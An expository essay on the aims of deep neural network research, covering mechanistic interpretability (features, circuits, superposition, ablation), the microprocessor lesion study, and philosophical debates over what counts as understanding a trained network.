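# Understanding, prediction, efficiency and generality as goals of research on deep neural networks

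## Deep neural networks and four aims of research on them

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic and a training procedure, but they don't write the rules that connect the input to the output. The training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until the outputs are good.

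Researchers study these networks with different aims. Some want a network to be right more often (prediction) or to use fewer resources (efficiency). Others want to find statements that hold for whole classes of networks (generality) or to explain in simple terms what a particular network does (understanding). These aims often help one another but sometimes conflict.

### What a network computes

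The basic unit of a network is the neuron, or node. It takes the numbers x₁, …, xₙ that arrive from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the neuron's output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A layer consists of many neurons side by side, and a deep network consists of many stacked layers.

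InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a useful example because researchers with very different aims have worked on it. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as a classifier of photographs. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers, and its output is a score for each of 1,000 categories. The network has 22 layers with just under seven million weights. Most of the layers are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. This builds in two assumptions about images, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls locality (nearby pixels are related) and translational invariance (a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the image).

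The weights come from training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of any deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number L that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which starts from random weights θ and repeats the step

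θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Together, the four components make up the training recipe. The learned computation is what the trained weights do to turn an input into an output, and someone can know the recipe without knowing the computation. Engineers set the goal of classifying images correctly, but *Deep Learning and Model Independence* (2025) describes how the network does so as "not programmed, but a product of the training."

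Most current language models use another architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. For a given token, a head scores the relevance of each token it can draw on, then adds a mixture of their information, weighted by those scores, to the stream. Other blocks, called multilayer perceptrons, transform the numbers at each position separately. Every component only adds to the stream, so the state at any layer is the starting state plus the sum of the contributions made so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one reason why transformers lend themselves to analysis part by part.

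### Features, circuits, ablation and superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the learned computation from a network's weights and activations. They have a small vocabulary for the parts they find, much of which goes back to *Zoom In* (2020). For that paper, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1.

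A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. In InceptionV1, some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, others to wheels, and others to dog heads. A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a fixed combination of several, which is a direction in the space of activations.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. One neuron in the later layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights show that window features excite it in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features excite it in the lower part. In small transformers, a circuit made of two kinds of attention head continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, a head in an early layer marks each position with the token that came before it. A later head uses these marks to find the C that followed the previous B,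 and predicts C again.

Weights that look like a mechanism could still be incidental, so researchers check by ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with a fixed value, often its mean over many inputs, and measuring what changes. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If a network solves 80 percent of a set of problems, but only 20 percent after a circuit is ablated, the circuit's score is 0.75. In the reverse test, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much performance remains.

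Single neurons are often hard to describe simply. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared visual property that explains the combination. They also found that the layer after the car detector described above has no neuron that detects only cars. That layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs.

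The proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in its activations than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them with little interference. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are common, but they don't prove superposition, because they can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

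### A visible program without a summary

Researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value in a trained network, and Simon and colleagues point out that few sciences have comparable access to what they study. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well. Together, the code and the trained weights are in one sense a complete description of the network.

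*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the formula a network amounts to is a complete mathematical expression of its behaviour but gives no useful understanding of it. The formula does not help anyone say why the network labelled a particular photograph "Eskimo dog". The common name "black box" is misleading, because the trained network's weights can all be read. The difficulty is that there are millions of them, and what each contributes depends on the others. Simon and colleagues likewise blame complexity, rather than opacity, for the lack of a theory of training.

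Very small networks are now a partial exception, because AI systems can read some of them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network for the video game Breakout whose weights Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote directly, without any training. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra then had to translate the weights into ordinary Python code without running the network or simulating the game. Both found that the network ignores the bricks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cannot yet write a strong Breakout network, also translated the weights, and its code matched the network in every game state.

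However, these weights were unusually easy to read. Astra had set only a few percent of them, following a strategy it had worked out beforehand, whereas a network trained on the game used nearly all of its weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares constructed and trained weights more systematically. Astra solved all 478 problems about weights that a program had constructed. On trained weights, its average pass rate fell from 100 to 84 percent as the problems grew harder, even where the answer did not depend on unseen data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

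### Four aims, applied to one classifier

For prediction, success means low error on cases not used in training. A researcher with this aim changes InceptionV1's architecture or training recipe, retrains it, and publishes its error rate on new images. Szegedy and colleagues did this in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest. Their winning entry combined the outputs of seven networks, and its five best guesses missed the correct label on only 6.67 percent of the test images. A known weakness of test error as a measure is that the test cases may differ from those that matter in use. The latest International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk." Low error on new cases is also the standard for predictions about the network itself, such as how far its loss will fall with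 more data.

Research on efficiency tries to get a result with less computation, memory or training data. Szegedy and colleagues also had this aim. They limited most of their models to 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and their network had a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 winner while being significantly more accurate. Much of the reduction came from compressing the data before applying large filters. In an early block of the network, 192 numbers describe each position in the image, and the network applies 32 filters to windows of five by five positions. Applying them directly would take 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications per position. InceptionV1 first compresses the 192 numbers to 16 and then applies the filters, which takes 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872 multiplications, about a tenth as many. A paper on efficiency reports numbers like these alongside the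 error rate, to show that the more efficient network is still accurate enough.

Someone who wants generality treats InceptionV1 as one member of a class of networks and tries to prove something about the class. A result's generality is the range of networks and data it covers, which its assumptions determine. A theorem of this kind inspired the design of InceptionV1. Arora and colleagues had proved, under very strong conditions, that if a large, very sparse network can represent the distribution of the data, one can construct the best pattern of connections layer by layer, by grouping neurons whose activations are correlated. Szegedy and colleagues used the theorem as a loose guide and wrote that it was still questionable whether their network's quality came from the principles behind its design. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, finds similar limits across the theory of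 deep learning. For instance, a theorem about very wide networks whose features hardly change during training may explain why training converges but not how features arise. Simon and colleagues hope for a different kind of generality, from a physics-like "learning mechanics" that would predict aggregate quantities of training.

Understanding, finally, requires a simple account that lets a person answer new questions about the network. Researchers disagree about what else it requires, but the ability to answer new questions can be measured. Barez and colleagues define "explanation utility" as the share of correct predictions people make about a network's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation, minus the share they make without it. An explanation that raises people's accuracy from 55 to 80 percent has a utility of 0.25.

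Olah and colleagues published an account of this kind for a small part of InceptionV1. They found that a curve detector gets positive weights from simpler curve detectors whose orientation matches the curve at each point along it, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The account can be checked because it implies what will happen after an edit to the weights. It was also specific enough for the researchers to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand and get something that behaved much like the original. However, they couldn't explain many of the smaller weights, and they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed understanding the network on a "zoomed out scale" as work to be done.

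### Two kinds of accuracy and two kinds of cost

Debates over these aims often center on the claim that gaining understanding means losing accuracy, but "accuracy" can mean two things here. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation can have high descriptive accuracy even when the network has low predictive accuracy. For example, if InceptionV1 mistakes a Siberian husky for an Eskimo dog, an accurate interpretation of InceptionV1 has to imply the same mistake.

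Murdoch and colleagues describe a common conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy. A practitioner can choose a model simple enough to read, which gives high descriptive accuracy but sometimes fits complex data worse, or train a complicated network and analyse it afterwards. The analysis doesn't change the network's predictions, so any errors it introduces are in the description of the network. "Interpretability costs accuracy" can thus mean that the readable model makes more mistakes or that the readable description of a good network is partly false, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Sanchez and Yu (2026) build on this distinction in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, and ask that predictive accuracy cover worst cases and important subgroups as well as the average.

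The resources needed to run a network also differ from those needed to explain it. Running InceptionV1 on a photograph takes about 1.5 billion operations, which Szegedy and colleagues considered reasonable for practical use in 2014. Explaining a fraction of the network took people thousands of hours. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic analysis takes researcher time as well as computing power, makes experiments more complex and slows iteration. Sanchez and Yu also consider human time and mental effort when assessing whether a method of interpretation is feasible.

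Making a network more efficient can make it harder to understand. Superposition, if it is real, lets a network use fewer neurons, but it leaves researchers with neurons that each have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The compression step that reduced the computation needed to run InceptionV1 also made the network harder to understand, though to a lesser degree. To display a curve detector's weights in readable form, Olah and colleagues had to multiply the compression weights by the filter weights, which ignores a nonlinear step between them.

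## What counts as understanding a network

An account that helps a person answer new questions about a network can describe how engineers trained it, what the trained network does with an input, or how the loss fell during training. People also use networks to understand other things, such as diseases and the weather. The common claim that nobody understands deep learning is hard to assess without knowing which of these it refers to.

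### Recipe, computation and course of training

People understand the training recipe best. Engineers know what the code does and a good deal about which choices tend to work. Sullivan (2022) points out in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that engineers have standard methods to stop a network from learning accidental features of its training examples. One of these, dropout, randomly omits neurons or connections during training.

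Knowing all this does not reveal the learned computation. Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of over 700,000 patients. It predicts a range of medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Astra's Breakout network is an example of the reverse, with readable weights but no training recipe to understand.

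A third object is the aggregate course of training, which includes how fast the loss falls, the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, and how much more data would improve the network. A learning mechanics would predict these quantities. Such a theory could predict the loss of InceptionV1 at every step of training without explaining how the network detects wheels or dog heads. Similarly, someone could know the car circuit in detail without knowing how long it took to form. The claim that nobody understands deep learning is therefore false of the recipe, partly true of the course of training, and largely true of the computation in big networks.

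Whether networks themselves understand anything is a different question. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that they often do, though in a fragmented way.

### Understanding the world by means of a network

A doctor may want to learn from the network Deep Patient why a patient developed schizophrenia, but have little interest in the network itself. Sullivan argues that the network's opacity is not the main obstacle to learning this.

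Sullivan's argument starts from a much simpler model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of racial segregation in which two types of actor occupy a grid. If more than 70 percent of an actor's neighbours are of the other type, the actor moves to the nearest free space. This repeats until nobody moves, and the result is a segregated board. Running the model in a different programming language, or with coins on a checkerboard, makes no difference. Schelling lacked evidence that people in real cities move for this reason, and until that evidence arrived, the model showed how segregation could come about but not why it had. Sullivan calls a lack of this kind of evidence "link uncertainty".

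Sullivan makes the same point about a climate model that needs to compute factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Climate scientists can ignore how the program does this as long as it gets the right answer. By analogy, doctors could ignore most of what happens inside Deep Patient, but they need evidence that the patterns it relies on are connected to the causes of disease. Sullivan accepts that knowing only how a network maps inputs to outputs would explain little, but argues that modellers know more than that. They know how they trained the network, and they can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

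Critics of this argument reply that the factorial is a special case, because someone who doesn't know how the program works can still state in one line what it computes. Nobody can do this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Even if images have only 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. The critics also doubt that link uncertainty can be separated from ignorance of the network. To find out whether a network relies on causes of a disease or on accidental correlations in hospital records, researchers have to learn which features it uses, and this is knowledge about the network. The second reply seems right for questions about why something happened, but Sullivan's claim holds up better for more modest uses, such as pointing researchers to a correlation worth investigating.

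In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) sets out what a scientist needs in order to understand why something happened. The scientist must have an explanation, which is an argument that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out irrelevant information. The explanation must be correct in its central respects. The scientist must also accept it, have a justification for accepting it, and be able to draw conclusions from it.

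Suppose a network has correctly predicted a thunderstorm. Beisbart turns the prediction into an argument. The first premise is that temperature, pressure and so on initially had the values x. The second is that later values depend on earlier ones in the way the network's function f describes. The conclusion is that the later values are y. This conclusion follows, but the second premise only restates the network. That premise might break down into laws of nature, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network cannot tell whether it does. An ordinary weather simulation is different because programmers built it on the Navier-Stokes equations, which are laws of fluid motion.

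One apparent counterexample is a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into its design, so Beisbart describes the case as "explanation in, explanation out." Beisbart still allows that networks can contribute to understanding as part of a longer investigation. For example, researchers ran another kind of machine learning model of global temperature with and without the human contribution to warming, and only the run that included it reproduced the observed rise. Such a comparison is evidence about a cause if there are independent reasons to trust the model. This puts Beisbart closer to Sullivan's critics, since on this view scientists have to know something about how a network works before its predictions can explain anything.

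### Criteria and counterexamples

When the network itself is the thing to be explained, several simple criteria of understanding suggest themselves. Each fails in at least one case.

The full list of weights describes a network completely, but having it is not enough to understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of natural science. Physicists observe a phenomenon and look for the mathematics behind it, while interpretability researchers have the exact mathematics and run experiments to find out what it means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. In their view, a good account is shorter than the observations and lets someone reproduce them. But a short description isn't always helpful. For example, a zip file holds the same information as the original in less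 space but is harder to read. Whether large networks have any short and readable description is a separate dispute.

Predicting a network's outputs correctly is also not enough to understand it. For example, a table with 10,000 entries could list every output of a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, including any mistakes. Someone with the table could predict the network perfectly without knowing how it adds. (Neuroscientists make a similar argument about models that predict brain activity.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also gives intermediate states s₁, s₂, … that closely match the network's activations x₁, x₂, … layer by layer.

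Sullivan's factorial example shows that two programs can get the same result by different steps. One program computes 7! by keeping a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. Another writes out the whole chain 7 × (6 × (5 × …)) down to 1 before it starts multiplying. Both return 5,040, but an accurate description of the first program's steps would be false of the second.

The feeling of having understood something is unreliable in a different way. Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who describes "a special kind of intellectual satisfaction" that comes with accepting an explanation, and warns that people have also felt it about explanations that explained very little. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recall an example from interpretability. Two research groups analysed networks trained on the same algebraic task, and each produced an account that appeared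 valid, but the mechanisms they described were incompatible, so at least one of the convincing accounts was wrong in some respect.

The ability to change a network's behaviour looks like a more objective test of understanding, though an imperfect one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) traces a version of this test to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who held that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. But engineers can often repair a network without finding out what caused the fault. For example, if InceptionV1 confuses huskies with Eskimo dogs, training it on more photographs of both may fix the problem. Predicting what a particular edit will do before making it is more impressive, and the account of curve detectors allowed Olah and colleagues to do this.

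Many philosophers favour a criterion for understanding based on what-if questions. According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, put that explanation in their own words, and work out what would have followed if the facts had been slightly different. Beisbart raises the case of a scientist who answers every such question by changing the input and running the network again. The answers are right, but the scientist could not have given any of them without the computer. In a second case, the scientist has watched so many runs that they can guess the results without help. Beisbart grants that this person grasps some connections in the subject, but the guesses do not rest on an explanation. Understanding therefore depends on how a person arrives at the answers, as well as on whether they are right.

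The last criterion is building a working version by hand. A hand-built version may work differently from the trained network, though building one is demanding and many people find it the most persuasive evidence of all. The two factorial programs illustrate this too, because a programmer who can write the first may have no idea that a given machine runs the second. Similarly, Astra's Breakout network ignores the bricks, but that is no evidence that a trained one does. Olah and colleagues' curve detector is better evidence because they took its design from the trained weights and then compared its responses with those of the original.

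These cases suggest that a person understands a learned computation to the extent that they have a compact account of it whose steps match steps in the network, and can use that account to answer new questions without running the network. They also need a reason to believe the account other than its appeal. These conditions are close to the ones Beisbart lists for understanding the weather.

### The microprocessor study

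Researchers who study networks can rarely check a method against the right answer, because nobody knows it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording avoided it by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and in Atari's early game console. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. They would have counted a method as successful if it had led towards this description.

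Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, which made it possible to simulate the state of every wire and of about 3,500 transistors. The simulation produced roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Interpretability researchers do much the same thing when they ablate a neuron. The results were:

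| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because it could suggest that some of the 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors", when no transistor is specific to a game. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, and the pattern of failures would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

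The other methods also found structure that was real but unhelpful:

- The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting it.
- Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of brains. In the chip, they were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction.
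- A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components picked out the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing. Neither reveals much about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording conclude that more data alone would not produce understanding, since they already had all the data there was. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) had already imagined a neuropsychologist who takes a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, maps which parts are necessary for which functions, and still can't say how a computer works. Jonas and Kording actually ran such an experiment, and it attracted wide attention. According to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post on the study, The Economist took it to mean that neuroscience's toolkit is "faulty". Benster calls the study controversial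 in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*.

The obvious objection is that brains differ from processors, and Jonas and Kording list many of the differences themselves. Brains are noisy, work in parallel and evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They answer that the chip should in most ways be the easier case, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no hidden parts. This answer is only partly convincing. Nearly half of the chip's transistors are individually indispensable, whereas brains have considerable redundancy, so a single lesion may not mean the same thing in both. Neural networks fall in between, because they are as open to inspection as the chip but often spread a feature over many neurons.

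Jonas and Kording also concede that booting a whole game is a coarse behaviour. They would have learned more from the lesions if they had been able to make the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Researchers who look for circuits in language models can isolate one narrow skill to some extent by choosing inputs that call for it, such as repeated text.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) offer another reply, that the fault lies in removing parts one at a time. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a very small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. First they disabled each neuron and each connection separately. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. But disabling neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections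 made almost no difference, so testing only neurons would have missed the importance of the one that mattered most.

They then disabled many combinations of parts and calculated a Shapley value for each part, a quantity from game theory. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the parts in the set S are working. The contribution of part i to that set is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

and the Shapley value is the average of this difference over the possible orders in which one could add the parts. There are too many orders to try, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000. On this measure neuron 0 came first. The analysis also found that one of its incoming connections lowers the score, which may be why removing the whole neuron does so little harm.

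Fakhar and Hilgetag thus show that a better experiment can correct a false ranking of parts. Their method doesn't fully answer Jonas and Kording's objection that even a correct map of which parts matter is only a first step. A researcher couldn't learn from an accurate ranking of the chip's transistors that the chip performs addition. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's workings separately to find out that the important connections let neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

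### Explanatory virtues

If no single criterion is enough, researchers need a way to compare accounts that are good in different respects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose one in *Evaluating Explanations*, drawing on several traditions in the philosophy of science. They count an account as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the network itself (rather than, say, a chatbot built around it), refers to things that really exist in the network, describes an unbroken chain of causes, and makes testable predictions. They then list virtues that make one such account better than another, and define most of them mathematically.

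An account's accuracy is the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to develop it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data. Simplicity has three possible measures, namely the number of things the account posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An account is hard to vary if no small edit would improve the quantity

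log(accuracy) − complexity.

This penalises accounts that people can patch whenever a prediction fails. Unification is the extent to which an account connects different observations:

unification = expected value of log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

Here E is the account and x₁, …, xₙ are the observations. Suppose an account implies that a network will give two photographs of a dog the same label, but not which of two equally likely labels it will give. Each photograph's label then has probability 1/2, and the two matching labels together also have probability 1/2. The ratio is (1/2) / (1/4) = 2, which is one bit of unification. If the two labels were independent under the account, the ratio would be 1 and the unification zero.

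The framework's hardest case is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation", a full trace of every multiplication and addition that leads from an input to the output. The trace meets all the conditions for a valid account. It is causal, exact and testable, and it amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. But it treats every input separately, so it unifies nothing. It is as complex as the network and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that an account can have many of the virtues and still be a bad explanation, and that simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most.

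This verdict on the trace is convincing, but the formula for unification doesn't fully support it. Any account that gives every output a probability of 1 has a ratio of 1, and so zero unification. That includes the trace, but it would also include a one-line rule that predicted every output perfectly. Only simplicity separates the two, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how to measure simplicity in interpretability is an open question. Some researchers measure it by how much computation a program needs to verify a claim about the network with the account's help, which doesn't involve a human reader.

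The framework is more useful for finding gaps in current methods. Circuit research, for example, is good at identifying causes and making testable predictions, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

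### Whether an account has to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the virtues as signs of truth, and hold that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Other philosophers deny that understanding requires truth. Scientists often use idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be false but make because they simplify a problem. The ideal gas, for instance, consists of molecules that take up no space and don't attract one another. No such gas exists, but the model helps students see why compressing a gas raises its pressure.

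Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, as long as the explanation fits the data and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. They do not have to believe it. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that an account can be false in central respects and still provide understanding. Copernicus wrongly thought that the planets move in circles, but he understood the solar system better than astronomers who put the Earth at its centre.

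Their opponents, called factivists, hold that understanding must consist of facts. Hills, for example, requires a correct belief about what explains what. Factivists can still accept that idealisations are useful. Insa Lawler argues that a false model can help people understand something without the falsehood being part of what they understand. On this view, Copernicus understood that the Earth goes round the Sun, but the circular orbits in his model were not part of that understanding. Beisbart leaves the question open, and rules out only explanations that are wrong in every respect.

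The account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 omits some weights and simplifies its diagrams. De Regt could say that it still provides understanding, because it is easy to reason with and fits what the neurons do. A factivist could agree that its readers understand something, but only the part that is true, namely which simpler detectors excite a curve detector and which inhibit it. If readers know what the account leaves out, both sides would expect it to succeed and fail in the same places. They disagree more sharply about readers who take a simplified account to be the whole truth, and who may answer most questions correctly but be confidently wrong about the rest.

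How much falsehood is acceptable in an account also depends on its purpose. In their companion paper on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the maxim that a network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a network's behaviour, but not to guarantee that the network is safe.

What counts as understanding also depends on what the account describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude idealised accounts from mechanistic interpretability because its purpose is to find the steps that a network actually goes through. They classify work by Varma and colleagues, which explains behaviour in terms of the "efficiency" of circuits, as an account that may aid prediction without describing real parts of the network. Idealisation is less of a drawback when the account describes the aggregate course of training. A theory can be right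 about how the loss falls even if it makes the false assumption that the network is infinitely wide.

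## Whether a trained network can be described in simple terms

If people need a compact description of a learned computation to understand it, they can only understand large networks that have one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that networks skilled at rich tasks probably don't. They conclude that, for now, the best way to understand networks is through how they learn.

### The incompressibility argument

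The argument consists of three premises and a conclusion:

- Understanding a system requires a compact description of it.
- Skill at a rich task requires a lot of information, most of which comes from the world.
- Most of that information is incompressible.
- The learned computation therefore has no compact working description, meaning a short description that could do the task about as well as the network. The training recipe does have a compact description.

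Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of priority, never loses. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 plausible options at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, and a rule that excluded half of them would hardly help. People have long tried to reduce the game to instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, which means any short list of the most important rules leaves out much of the skill.

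General knowledge has even less pattern. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object. A network that matched people at all of this would have to store a similar amount of information.

The argument doesn't apply to narrow tasks. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. By tracing its weights, they found a strategy that can be stated in one sentence: the network mainly suppresses false matches between the two images and does less to detect true ones.

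The architecture, loss and learning rule fit into a few pages of code, but the recipe also includes the training data. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact" and asks whether summary statistics could replace it in the description. Lillicrap and Kording accept that there is no simple way to communicate the data. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares knowing only the recipe to gardening, where people can plant, water and weed without knowing how a tomato plant works.

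### Accounts too long to remember

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the argument to current models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably make the model far smaller.

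However, people understand many things that they can't keep in mind all at once. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 as a hierarchy of parts, for example, and can look up whichever one they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for such aids in their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people could understand all of a network's important behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and memory devices. A weaker version covers only most of it. They offer no argument for either version, but they think mechanistic interpretability will fail if the weaker one is false.

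A long account is only useful if people can understand one part without reading all the others. Someone can follow InceptionV1's car detector without knowing how the network recognises dogs, but this gets harder in the next layer, where neurons that detect dogs also carry the car feature. The number of connections between an account's parts is therefore a bigger obstacle than its length, but the incompressibility argument is mainly about length.

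### Facts and games

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They traced the skill to five layers with about 50,000 neurons but couldn't explain how those layers work, and they came to think that there might be no explanation of the usual kind. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. In a task of pure memorisation, no general property of the input determines the answer, so the intermediate steps have nothing general to represent, and the only accurate account is a table of names and answers.

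This supports the claim that many facts are incompressible, but it doesn't make the network as a whole unintelligible. Researchers could state that these five layers look up an athlete's sport, and put the table in an appendix. Readers would then know what the layers contribute without memorising the table, though not how the neurons produce the answers. Many tasks also combine a rule with exceptions. English plurals, for instance, are usually formed by adding "s", but a network must memorise exceptions such as "children". A description of this skill could consist of the rule and a list of exceptions.

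Go is a worse example for Lillicrap and Kording than balloons, because a network can become strong at Go without any data from the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short. In the strict mathematical sense, an object's compressibility depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. By this measure, AlphaZero's megabytes of weights are highly compressible, because a short training program outputs them. But running that program takes thousands of hours on specialised processors. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and quick to use.

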